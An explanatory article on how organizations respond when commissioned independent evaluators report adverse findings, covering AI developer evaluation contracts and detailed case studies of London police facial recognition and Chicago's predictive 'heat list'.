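# What happens when commissioned independent evaluators contradict the organization deploying the technology

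## What is a commissioned independent evaluation, and how can an organization respond to a bad result?

A commissioned independent evaluation is an assessment of a technology by outsiders. The organization that uses or sells the technology, called the deploying organization, requests the assessment, pays for it or makes it possible by granting special access. Police forces commission evaluations of cameras and prediction software, drug companies of medicines, and AI developers of their models. Sometimes the outsiders reach an adverse finding, meaning one that contradicts the organization's claims or weakens its case for deployment. The organization must then decide how to respond.

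An evaluation can meet the definition of "commissioned" without payment. London's Metropolitan Police gave academics special access to its trials of live facial recognition, and that access is enough for their study to qualify.

Organizations risk a bad result because people trust an outsider's approval more than the organization's own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's safety claims, bring in an independent method and add expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds a commercial benefit, since a credible audit can persuade hesitant companies and government agencies to adopt AI. An evaluator's approval is credible only if the same evaluator could have published a negative result.

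Commissioned evaluation differs from several similar kinds of scrutiny. A regulator acts under a law and can usually demand documents and impose penalties. Internal auditors are on the organization's own staff. A journalist works from outside, without permission, and a whistleblower is an insider who discloses something without permission. A commissioned evaluator enters by agreement, sees material that the journalist cannot get, and normally signs a contract governing what they may disclose. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company knows its own systems but has a conflict of interest, while outsiders may have no conflict but often lack the access they need to judge risk. Commissioned evaluation is an attempt to give that access to people without the conflict.

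Some evaluations are hard to classify. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, but when a developer lets it test an unreleased model, the test is a commissioned evaluation because the developer could have refused.

### Four facts about independence

To judge how independent an evaluation is, it helps to know who pays for it, who sets its scope, and who controls data access and publication. Readers can infer very little from the word "independent" on the cover page.

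Who pays for an evaluation matters because the evaluator may not want to lose a client. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its Claude models, and Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for evaluators that have no other significant business with the developer and take no payment that depends on the findings. Charitable funding does not fully solve this problem. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the Forum's twelve member organizations have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and staff.

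Scope is the set of questions the evaluator may ask. A drug company that commissions a comparison of its pill with a placebo will not learn whether a cheaper rival works just as well. Control over scope is easy to miss because every sentence in the report can be true. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and to widen the scope when new issues turn up.

How much an evaluator can check depends on its access. In November 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the arrangement gave them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. An evaluator with limited access may honestly report finding no problem even if one exists.

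An organization may also have a say in what evaluators publish. Anthropic lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but keeps the right to review and approve reports from firms new to the work, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

These four facts vary separately. For example, whether evaluators are paid does not determine whether they can publish. Developers also choose their own evaluators, which experts raised as a concern in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, whatever the contract permits. Bak-Coleman's follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), makes this argument through an invented evaluator who fears that a harsh report will end the invitations. The story illustrates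 the incentive and does not document a real case, but it is hard to see what contract clause would remove that incentive.

### What the contract allows

Three AI industry terms recur in these disputes. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time; Brundage and colleagues include systems up to a year behind the best. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards, often with a summary of outside testers' findings. A risk report is a developer's periodic argument about how much danger its models pose. The nonprofit evaluator METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR employee-like access and publication of its results.

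Suppose an outside team tests a frontier model and finds that it gave useful help with a cyberattack in 30 of 100 attempts, even with every safeguard switched on. The team worked partly from internal logs that the developer showed it. What can the public learn?

The team will almost certainly have signed a non-disclosure agreement, a contract to keep what it learns confidential. Unless the agreement includes exceptions, the team cannot disclose the figure of 30 in 100, so the exceptions matter more than the agreement itself.

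A review right lets the developer see the draft and comment before publication, but not block it. For example, the developer might point out that a dozen of the attempts ran on an outdated version of the model. The team can correct the number, or explain why it disagrees, and then publish. Such review is legitimate. *How to Manage Pressure to Change Reports* (2019), an article in the *American Journal of Evaluation*, says that clients may not ask evaluators to distort their findings, but that evaluators should be as open to criticism as anyone else. Most research universities in the United States and Canada give industrial sponsors a similar right with a time limit. According to *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*, their policies allow a delay, usually of less than six months, which is long enough to remove the sponsor's confidential information and prepare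 patent applications.

A redaction right goes further, because it lets the developer remove specified non-public information from the report. Some removals protect the public. In an article summarised by the UK AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for maximum transparency but would still withhold sensitive details about chemical, biological or cyber hazards and about ways around a model's safeguards. Other removals are harder to judge, because what a developer regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to assess the risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this leads to arguments and redactions. In the invented case, the developer might remove the description of the logs, which gives readers their reason to believe the number.

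Redaction disclosure balances the organization's power to cut material by giving the evaluator the right to tell readers that material is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it. The second part of that right is important. According to Stan, OpenAI has said that its reviewers can say when it made large cuts, but a reader who knows only that something was cut cannot tell whether it was a product name or the main evidence.

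A publication veto is a contractual right to forbid publication altogether. A contract can grant one without using the word "veto", because a right to "approve" or "sign off on" a report has the same effect if the organization is free to refuse.

No common standard sets which of these terms an AI evaluator should get. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators working inside a company may see or how they should report it.

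### Seven ways to respond

An organization that receives an adverse finding can accept it and change course, dispute the method, reframe the result, delay it, block it, replace the evaluator, or ignore the report.

Organizations sometimes accept a bad result, though this gets little news coverage. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States tested AI models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed.

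Disputing the method is also a respectable response if the organization does it openly, since evaluators make mistakes. Sir Stephen Sedley, a retired Court of Appeal judge, examined what British ministries did with research they had commissioned from outsiders. Sedley (2016) wrote in *Missing Evidence* that doubts about a study's quality do not ordinarily justify holding it back, and that the department should publish it together with its objections, which lets readers weigh the two.

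Reframing means presenting an evaluation as more favourable than its text supports, by selecting findings, using a different measure or offering a rival analysis. The developer in the invented case could announce that its model "resisted most attacks in independent testing", which is accurate but omits that nearly a third got through. Organizations also try to change the text before anyone else reads it. Social Science Space (2016) reports on a comparison of evaluators in four countries and describes pressure ranging from requests for more positive wording to requests to misinterpret results.

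Delaying a study can do as much damage as suppressing it if the decision goes ahead in the meantime. Sedley found good evidence that British government departments delayed studies, in some cases because the findings were politically awkward. Academics also delay publication. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* describes a survey of over 2,000 life scientists in which 20% had delayed a publication by more than six months, and 28% of that group had done so to slow the spread of unwanted results. This last group, roughly one in eighteen of the scientists surveyed, includes people who chose to hold back their own work as well as those whose sponsors insisted.

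The bluntest response to a bad result is to block its publication. Boots Pharmaceuticals tried to stop university researchers from publishing a study in which its thyroid drug Synthroid did no better than generic versions. In 2007, according to Sedley, the British home secretary withheld research that failed to support a plan to deny visas to spouses if either partner was under 21.

An organization can also replace the evaluator, which attracts less attention because it can let the contract lapse. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

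Finally, an organization can ignore a report. Whether that is misconduct depends on the report. Patton's *Misuse* discusses the evaluation theorist Marvin Alkin, who asked whether ignoring a poorly done evaluation might be perfectly appropriate. Alkin wanted to consider the quality of the work and the intentions of its users before calling anything misuse.

One organization may use several of these responses in turn, and each can make the next one easier. Delaying the report until after the purchase lets the buyer ignore it without consequence. A loud dispute over method gives the organization a reason to hire another evaluator. Some evidence suggests that these responses cluster. In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) asked researchers who had run health trials whether the funder of one trial had done any of seven things, among them delaying the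 results, asking for altered conclusions and trying to discredit the team. Eighteen researchers said yes to at least one. Between them they reported 32 instances, so some must have met more than one tactic over the same trial.

### The reports nobody sees

All of this rests on cases that became public, which is a serious limitation because a successfully suppressed report leaves no public record. Known cases therefore overrepresent failed suppression and cannot be used to estimate how common suppression is. For example, if companies in one industry tried to suppress five adverse reports and failed every time, while companies in another tried to suppress a hundred and failed with five, a newspaper reader would see five scandals in each industry.

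Surveys avoid part of the problem by asking evaluators in confidence. For *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, Morris and Clark (2013) sent an anonymous questionnaire to a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association. Of those who replied, 42% reported pressure from a key stakeholder to misrepresent findings, usually to make them look better than the evaluator thought they were. According to Social Science Space, 70% of pressured evaluators in the United States, 49% in Germany and 90% in Switzerland had faced such pressure more than once.

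But only 37% of the American sample replied, and people with a grievance may be more likely to answer. The true share could be anywhere from about 16%, if none of the non-respondents had felt pressure, to about 79%, if all of them had. McCrabb and colleagues did the same calculation for their own survey and got a range of 9% to 59% around their headline figure of 18%. They regard 18% as an underestimate because they drew their sample from researchers who had published trials, so it could not include a trial that a funder had kept entirely unpublished. This gap also makes one of their results hard to interpret. No researcher with industry funding reported any suppression, which might mean that companies had not suppressed trials, that the sample was too small to detect it, or that companies had prevented the trials from being published at all.

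A missing report has not necessarily been suppressed. Sedley found no recent evidence that British departments had suppressed research indefinitely, but he did find that some, including the Foreign Office, did not know what research they had commissioned. In *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, Rutter interprets the inquiry's findings mainly as evidence of disorganisation.

Softened or withheld negative findings are at least as hard to count in frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues write that developers grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that published information rarely shows whether anyone has softened or withheld a finding. For government, Sedley proposed a single searchable register of all externally commissioned research, so that anyone could compare the studies departments had ordered with those that were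 published.

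## What happened when academics contradicted the London police on live facial recognition?

London's Metropolitan Police let two University of Essex academics watch its facial recognition trials from inside the control room. They were Pete Fussey, a criminologist, and Daragh Murray, a specialist in human rights law. Their highly critical report came out in July 2019. The force did not block its publication, and within a year was using the technology in ordinary policing. The case shows how an organization can respond to an adverse finding without suppressing it.

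### How the cameras work

A live facial recognition system compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. In the London trial, as described in Fussey and Murray's (2019) *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, officers fixed cameras to poles or to a van, usually two at a time. Software picked out each face in the video, converted it into a "digital signature" and compared that signature with those of everyone on the watchlist. Each comparison produced a score for how alike the two faces were. If the score reached the face-match threshold, a level the police had chosen beforehand, the software sent an alert showing the two pictures side by side.

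An officer in the control room then judged whether the pictures showed the same person. If they seemed to, colleagues on the street tried to stop that person and check their identity. According to the force's documents, the system immediately discarded the signatures of people who matched nobody.

Lowering the threshold makes the software find more wanted people but also flag more innocent ones, and raising it reduces both. Much of the later argument about racial bias depends on this setting.

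### Who commissioned the Essex study?

The Metropolitan Police commissioned the study, according to Thompson's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (2019) and Davies's *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police* (2019). But the University of Essex described the work as "independently-funded" in *New report raises concerns over Met Police trials of live facial recognition* (2019).

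According to the report, the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder of British research, paid for the work through a larger project on human rights and technology. The police did not pay the academics, but they gave them access, which makes the study a commissioned evaluation. South Wales Police ran the other large British trial. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, paid for most of that scheme on condition that the force commission an independent evaluation, which Cardiff University carried out.

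Fussey and Murray had good access to the London police. Fussey sat in the control room, went to briefings and planning meetings, and talked to officers on the street, while Murray analysed the force's legal documents. They write that nobody in the force refused to speak to them and that they met no obstacles. The force saw a draft and had the right to point out factual errors and add a reply.

The force was also writing its own technical evaluation. The two teams talked beforehand so that both would use the same statistics. The public argument that followed was almost entirely about what to do with numbers both sides accepted.

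### What the academics found

The force held ten trials between August 2016 and February 2019. Fussey and Murray observed the last six, two each in Stratford, Soho and Romford. The software sent 46 alerts during those six trials. The academics excluded three that came before the street teams were in position and one that repeated an earlier match, which left 42.

Officers compared the pictures and rejected 16 of the 42 as unconvincing. They tried to stop the other 26 people and lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 people whose identity they checked, 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

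The software was only part of the problem, because in those 22 cases an officer had also compared the two faces and believed the match. Fussey and Murray called human judgement of the matches "extremely unreliable" and described a "presumption to intervene". Sometimes the control room radioed a description to the street team while officers were still debating whether the match was correct, and each time the team went after the person. In the second Romford trial, officers on the street could see the alerts on handheld devices. They frequently overruled control-room decisions to leave somebody alone, but never a decision to stop somebody.

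The watchlists were also flawed. Staff assembled them by hand from several databases, sometimes by taking screenshots of custody photographs, so the entries were often out of date. Officers stopped some people over serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, then arrested them for lesser matters that would probably not have put them on the list. The term "wanted" was also vague, covering both people with a court warrant against them and people the police wished to question.

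Murray's legal analysis was at least as damaging. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a public body that interferes with privacy must show that the interference is "necessary in a democratic society" and has a legal basis clear enough for people to foresee how officials will use it. No British statute expressly authorised live facial recognition. The force claimed implicit authority from several sources. The academics thought only two of these, the common law and the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, could conceivably provide it, and both were ambiguous. They also found that the force had not seriously considered less intrusive alternatives. They thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the London trials unlawful, but drew no conclusion about police facial recognition in general.

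The academics doubted whether these were trials at all. The force had a plan for measuring technical performance but no clear plan for finding out whether the cameras helped policing. It had also mixed research with real operations, which confused the question of consent. Walking around the cameras was a way to decline to take part in the research, but it could also look suspicious to the police. In one place the detour added 18 minutes. Berlin had avoided much of this problem by putting volunteers on its watchlist. Britain's Biometrics Commissioner, an official watchdog, told MPs in March 2019 that police tended to regard a trial as "something you try before you use it operationally". The Commissioner thought a trial should end with an evidence-based decision about whether to go ahead.

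Fussey and Murray called for all live trials to stop until these concerns had been addressed. But the Metropolitan Police had held its last public trial five months earlier and now had to decide whether to start using the cameras routinely.

### An error rate of 81%, or of 0.1%

News coverage of the report focused on the claim that the system was wrong four times out of five. According to Thompson, the force replied that its error rate was 0.1%.

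Police confirmed eight of the 42 alerts, and the remaining 34 are 81% of the total. The 0.1% figure is the number of errors divided by the number of faces the cameras scanned. Paul Bischoff, a privacy advocate, explained the difference to Verdict in these terms. If all 34 unconfirmed alerts were errors, a rate of 0.1% implies that the cameras scanned about 34,000 faces.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch describes a later deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020, when the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and the software produced seven false alerts and one correct one. The false alerts made up 87.5% of all alerts and 0.08% of all faces scanned.

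Both calculations are right, but they measure different things. The small number is roughly the chance that an innocent passer-by will set off an alert, and the large number is the chance that an alert identifies the wrong person. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the large number, as does anyone judging whether the stops are justified, though a shopper might reasonably care about the small one.

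The figures are so far apart because wanted people are rare in a crowd. Suppose 10,000 people walk past, three of them on the watchlist, and the software finds two of those three but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It will send about ten false alerts and two true ones, so about 83% of its alerts will be wrong. If 300 of the 10,000 were on the watchlist, the same software would find 200 of them and still send about ten false alerts, so only about 5% of its alerts would be wrong.

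The force's measure would also give a perfect score of zero to a system that never sent an alert. A British Transport Police pilot at London stations came close to this in 2026. It scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Its error rate per face was 0.0003%, even though its only alert was wrong.

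The 81% figure also needs correcting, as Fussey and Murray themselves pointed out. Police never checked 20 of the 42 alerts, either because officers had rejected the match or because the person disappeared. The academics therefore warned readers not to conclude that the software had been right only eight times, and they avoided the term "false positive". Headlines that said over 80% of the people flagged were innocent went further than the evidence. The share of wrong alerts lies between 33% (the 14 proven errors) and 81%. If officers were right about all 16 matches they rejected, the range narrows to between 71% and 81%, so the headlines were probably not far off.

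Cardiff University's evaluators in South Wales used another definition, which counts an alert as false if the human operator rejects it. By that definition, 38% of London's alerts were false. The definition is hard to recommend because London's officers often believed wrong matches, which it would not count as false.

| Calculation for the six London trials | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
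| 34 unconfirmed alerts ÷ 42 alerts | 81% | How often did an alert fail to lead to a confirmed match? |
| 14 mistaken stops ÷ 22 completed stops | 64% | When police stopped someone, how often was it the wrong person? |
| 16 rejected alerts ÷ 42 alerts | 38% | How often did officers disbelieve the software? |
| False alerts ÷ all faces scanned | 0.1% | How likely was a passer-by to set off a false alert? |

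### The force's answer

The force declined the chance to put its case in the report and complained after publication instead. Thompson reports that Duncan Ball, a deputy assistant commissioner, objected to the report's "negative and unbalanced tone" and maintained that the pilot had successfully identified wanted offenders.

The police disputed the method and reframed the findings. Their 0.1% figure was a legitimate statistic, but it addressed only one of the criticisms. The choice of denominator had no bearing on the criticisms about the legal basis and the out-of-date watchlist, and it didn't change the number of mistaken stops, which was 14. The police also chose not to reply. If they had, readers could have weighed the findings and the objections side by side, as Sedley recommended for government research.

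The force set aside the report's main recommendation and went ahead. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) dates the force's operational use from 2020, and the Oxford Circus deployment took place seven months after the report came out. The smaller recommendations may have had some effect. According to the University of Essex's *Report on the police use of facial recognition technology identifies significant concerns*, the study influenced police processes and came up in Parliament, though the university is not a neutral judge of its own prize-winning research. The force had also made some improvement before publication, defining more tightly from December 2018 who could go on a watchlist.

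### What the Bridges judgment settled

The courts soon had a chance to test the academics' legal argument in a case against a different force, South Wales Police. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, brought the case with the support of the civil rights group Liberty. The High Court ruled against him in 2019, but the Court of Appeal reversed that result in August 2020 in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. According to the University of Essex, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, another official watchdog, had made the Essex human rights analysis a central part of a submission to the appeal.

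The judges found that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, so its use of the technology was not "in accordance with the law". They also found that its data protection assessment was deficient and that it had never taken the reasonable steps equality law required to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

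The court did not ban live facial recognition. It accepted that the intrusion on Bridges had been proportionate, and it let forces fix the main fault by writing clearer policies, without a new Act of Parliament. The ruling confirmed Fussey and Murray's warning that a court could find the legal basis too vague. They had also stressed that no law explicitly authorised the technology, but the judgment gave campaigners much less than they wanted on that point. The case concerned only South Wales, so the ruling did not decide whether the London trials had been legal. By then the Metropolitan Police had been using the cameras operationally for months.

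The equality finding meant that every police force with these cameras now needed someone to produce evidence about bias.

### The 2023 laboratory test

The Metropolitan Police obtained Home Office money for testing in August 2021. With South Wales Police, it turned to the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, which won the contract at the end of that year. This second evaluation was fully commissioned, since the police chose and paid the evaluator. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reported the results.

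The laboratory recruited 405 people, mostly through agencies that supply film extras, along with a group of police cadets. They mingled with the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022 and walked past the cameras about 4,000 times in all. Afterwards the laboratory replayed the video against a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs, some 20 times longer than any list the police had used on the street. It chose such a long list because false matches are so rare with a normal watchlist that there would have been almost nothing to analyse.

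At the software's default threshold of 0.60, the participants set off 12 false matches in about 4,000 passes, or 0.3%. Mansfield divided this rate by 17.8, because a watchlist of 10,000 gives the software that many times fewer chances to make a mistake, and arrived at 0.017%, or one false alert for every 6,000 people. This was a considerable improvement on earlier versions, which had wrongly flagged about one person in 1,000 and missed 28% of the people they should have recognised.

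The test had a narrower scope than the Essex study. It examined the algorithm, particularly whether it treated different groups alike. It did not include the officers, so it could not show whether people in the control room had become any better at rejecting bad matches. It also did not examine whether the watchlists were accurate or the deployments lawful.

The answer depended on the threshold. The last three columns of the table count the people whom the software wrongly matched to someone on the long watchlist. The laboratory tested the 0.60 threshold twice, the second time with looser face-detection settings.

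| Threshold | Watchlisted people recognised | Passes with a false match | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.60, looser detection | 89% | 0.30% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

At a setting of 0.56, two thirds of the people wrongly matched were Black, an imbalance very unlikely to be due to chance. At 0.60 and above, Mansfield found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups and recommended that police use 0.60 or higher where they could.

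### Does "no significant difference" mean "no bias"?

Each side emphasized the results that supported its position. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), published on the police's own Science & Technology in Policing website, reported that the differences between groups were not significant at some settings. Big Brother Watch (2023) responded that the laboratory had confirmed "significant race and sex biases" and had merely told police how to mitigate them. On race, at least, the table supports both statements, because the software makes more mistakes with Black faces and a high enough threshold removes nearly all of the mistakes.

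The Metropolitan Police continued to use the system and cited the lack of statistically significant bias at 0.60 or higher. In August 2025, Fussey publicly argued that the sample was too small to support the force's claim, according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*.

The force's claim about the default threshold rests on the seven people wrongly matched in the laboratory's test at 0.60 with the looser detection settings. Black participants made 29% of the passes, so about two of the seven would be expected to be Black if the system were unbiased, and about three if it wrongly matched Black people at twice the rate of everyone else. Three were Black, but seven errors are too few to distinguish between those two possibilities. White participants made 45% of the passes and would have accounted for about three of the seven if errors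 had fallen evenly, yet none of the seven was White.

The laboratory's definition of fairness made this harder to see, because one of its criteria counted a system as equitable if the difference between groups was not statistically significant. The fewer errors a test produces, the easier that criterion is to meet, even if the software treats groups differently. Mansfield also used searches with still photographs to estimate error rates by group for a typical London watchlist. At a threshold of 0.60, the estimate was one false match in 4,300 for Black men and below one in 10,000 for White men. These estimates also rest on a handful of errors, but they do not suggest equal treatment.

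A reasonable defence of the force's position is that false alerts at high thresholds are too rare for an imbalance among them to matter much in practice. Mansfield's criteria allowed for this. But that is different from saying the test showed no bias, and the defence holds only if police keep the threshold high.

Police forces may not want to raise the threshold. They also use software that searches old custody photographs for a face in a still image, and this software, a different product, turned out to be biased in some circumstances. Raising its threshold greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that a previously effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit", according to documents described in Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, and the increase was soon reversed. According to *Accuracy and equitability evaluation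 of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID*, police chiefs said that training and existing procedures protected the public from the bias, while officials asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter.

Results from London's streets have since added to the doubts. In October 2025 the Metropolitan Police published a review of a year in which it scanned more than three million faces, and 80% of the people wrongly flagged were Black, according to Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* (2025). That percentage alone cannot prove bias, because one would also need to know how many people the system wrongly flagged and who was walking past the cameras, but it is not what one would expect from a system with "no bias".

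Essex Police, which has no connection with the university's 2019 study, responded differently to an unfavorable finding. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the force paused its use of live facial recognition after academics found that its cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnicities.

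### Where things stood in late 2026

Seven years after the Essex report, the Metropolitan Police was using live facial recognition more than ever. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that static cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and that the force recorded 10.5% less crime in the area than a year earlier. A comparison with the previous year cannot show that the cameras caused the fall. Fussey and Murray complained in 2019 that the trials were badly designed for finding out whether the technology helped policing, and these figures don't answer that question either.

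Opponents have had little success. Zoë Garbett, a member of the London Assembly, called in February 2026 for the London police to stop using the technology immediately. The same year, the High Court rejected a challenge to the force's policy, according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. One of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, had shown officers bank cards and a passport but could not convince them that the software was wrong. He has pledged to appeal.

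The government has accepted one of the academics' central complaints, that the law needs improving. It ran a consultation from December 2025 to February 2026. On 4 November 2026 the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced plans for a statute that would give police specific powers and obligations, along with an independent body to monitor them. Forces would have to show that their technology had been through rigorous independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. In extreme cases the new body could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The Home Office also mentioned in the announcement an £11 million investment to triple the number of facial recognition vans.

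None of this was law yet. The current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plan on 17 November but said several things were missing from it. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists open questions including whether the oversight body would have enough resources and who would decide whether a technology works and is acceptable. Webster was still waiting for the government to put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

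## What happened when evaluations of predictive policing and gunshot detection were unfavourable?

London's Metropolitan Police accepted the Essex academics' figures but disputed what they meant. When a 2016 study was unfavourable, the Chicago Police Department argued that the researchers had tested an old version of its system. Any organization that regularly updates its software can say this about almost any evaluation. It is sometimes a good argument, but it can also make a system impossible to evaluate.

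### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2012 the Chicago police began using a computer model, built by the Illinois Institute of Technology, to rank people by their risk of involvement in gun violence. The resulting Strategic Subject List became known as the "heat list". The first version drew on research by the sociologist Andrew Papachristos, who had noticed that people who commit crimes alongside violent associates are at greater risk. The software counted how many people arrested with a given person had later become murder victims, did the same for the associates of those people, and turned the counts into a risk score. Headquarters staff adjusted the ranking using police intelligence. In March 2013 they sent 426 names to the commanders of the city's 22 police districts, with almost no guidance on what to do with them.

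*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) examined what happened over the following year. All three researchers worked at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization. The National Institute of Justice, a research agency of the US Department of Justice, funded both the pilot and the evaluation. The police supplied confidential arrest records, gave interviews and let the researchers watch management meetings. The department had also contracted RAND to evaluate the model, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020), so the evaluation was commissioned even though the grant money was federal.

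The police were unwilling to choose which high-risk people went on the list by lottery, which would have allowed the cleanest test. Saunders and colleagues instead used a quasi-experimental design, which imitates an experiment without random assignment. Some people with high scores had never made the list, partly because headquarters used its discretion and partly because some districts had more high scorers than others. The researchers started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a murder victim. They gave the most weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, criminal record and risk score, which left a comparison group equivalent to about 273 people.

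| Outcome within a year | Estimated likelihood for listed people, relative to the comparison group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 times | 0.58 |
| Victim of murder | 1.04 times | 0.96 |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 times | 0.33 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 times | 0.01 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the list made no difference. Only the last result is hard to explain by chance. Being on the list did not make people measurably safer, but people on it were much more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

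That result is based on nine arrested people from the list and five from the matched group. The police explained it to the researchers by saying that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, the list may have helped to solve crimes without preventing any. Alternatively, headquarters may have used its intelligence to pick people whom officers already suspected of violence, and who were therefore more likely to be arrested with or without the list. Matching on arrest records cannot rule that out.

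Saunders and colleagues also found that Chicago as a whole had about four fewer homicides a month after the list appeared, a statistically significant drop. To check whether the list explained it, they reran the analysis as if the list had started earlier, trying each month back to October 2012. They found a larger drop every time, which showed that homicides were already falling before the list existed.

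Only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year had been on the list. Most commanders also paid little attention to the list, and nobody mentioned it in 33 of the 48 presentations the researchers watched at management meetings. Officers mainly responded by contacting listed people more often, and these people already had a lot of contact with the police.

### "We are now using Version 5"

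The RAND study appeared online on 12 August 2016. Five days later the Chicago Police Department responded with a press release, *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016). The department accepted that RAND had found no benefit in the early programme but called the findings "no longer relevant". It was now using Version 5, which it described as "more than 3 times as accurate", and was developing Version 6.

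This was a reasonable answer for the prediction model. Version 1 looked only at a person's associates, while Version 5 relied on the person's own recent history, such as whether they had been shot or arrested for a violent offence. We can therefore infer little about Version 5 from Version 1's poor results. The police also correctly pointed out that RAND had not set out to test the model's accuracy. Saunders and colleagues had acknowledged the improvements too, citing the developers' figure that 29% of the 400 highest-ranked people in a later version became involved in gun violence within 18 months.

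A more accurate list does not solve the more important problem RAND found, which was that officers did not know what to do with the names. The police replied that they now had a proper intervention, called Custom Notifications, in which officers visited high-risk people at home with community members and social workers. The press release presented RAND's study as an evaluation of the first few months of these visits. But the researchers had followed people for a year, and only one of the 22 districts had been using anything like the visits at the time. RAND had barely tested Custom Notifications, so its study could not show that an early form had failed or that the current form worked.

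"More than 3 times as accurate" is also hard to interpret, because the press release gives neither the measure nor the underlying figures. If it meant the share of murder victims who appeared on the list, tripling would raise that share from just under 1% to about 2%. Saunders and colleagues had warned about this kind of claim in their study. In their example, a model that goes from finding one future killer per 100,000 people to finding six has improved by 500% but still misses nearly all of them.

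The "outdated version" reply is fair if the update fixes what the evaluator criticised and someone independent tests the new version. Without that test, the organization can give the same reply to every evaluation. More than three years passed between the first list and RAND's publication, and by then the developers had moved on by four versions. At that pace, every evaluation of this kind would be out of date when it was published.

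Chicago's police said they were already working with RAND to evaluate current and future efforts, and an extension of their federal grant was meant to pay for evaluations of Versions 5 and 6. But the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that neither the police nor RAND ever evaluated Versions 2 to 5. According to *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, Hollywood's slides for a 2024 workshop, the police stopped work on Version 6 and had RAND evaluate their real-time crime centres instead.

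The speed of development cannot excuse the failure to check Version 5's predictions. The police did not update anyone's score between August 2016, the month of the press release, and January 2019. That was nearly two and a half years, more than twice as long as RAND had followed the first list. An evaluator could have checked the predictions without fieldwork by taking the August 2016 scores and counting who was later shot.

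Papachristos, whose research had inspired the list, disagreed with the police's view that the study's age was the main issue. Bryan reported in *CPD's 'Heat List' Should Be More Transparent, Police Researcher Says* that Papachristos argued nobody would know what worked until the department disclosed how people got on the list and what officers did with it.

### How the list ended

By July 2018 the programme had grown from a list of 426 names to risk scores for 399,412 people. Anyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, got a score, but a gunshot victim with no arrest record did not. The Chicago Office of Inspector General, a city watchdog that the police had not hired, reviewed the last two versions and published its findings in January 2020.

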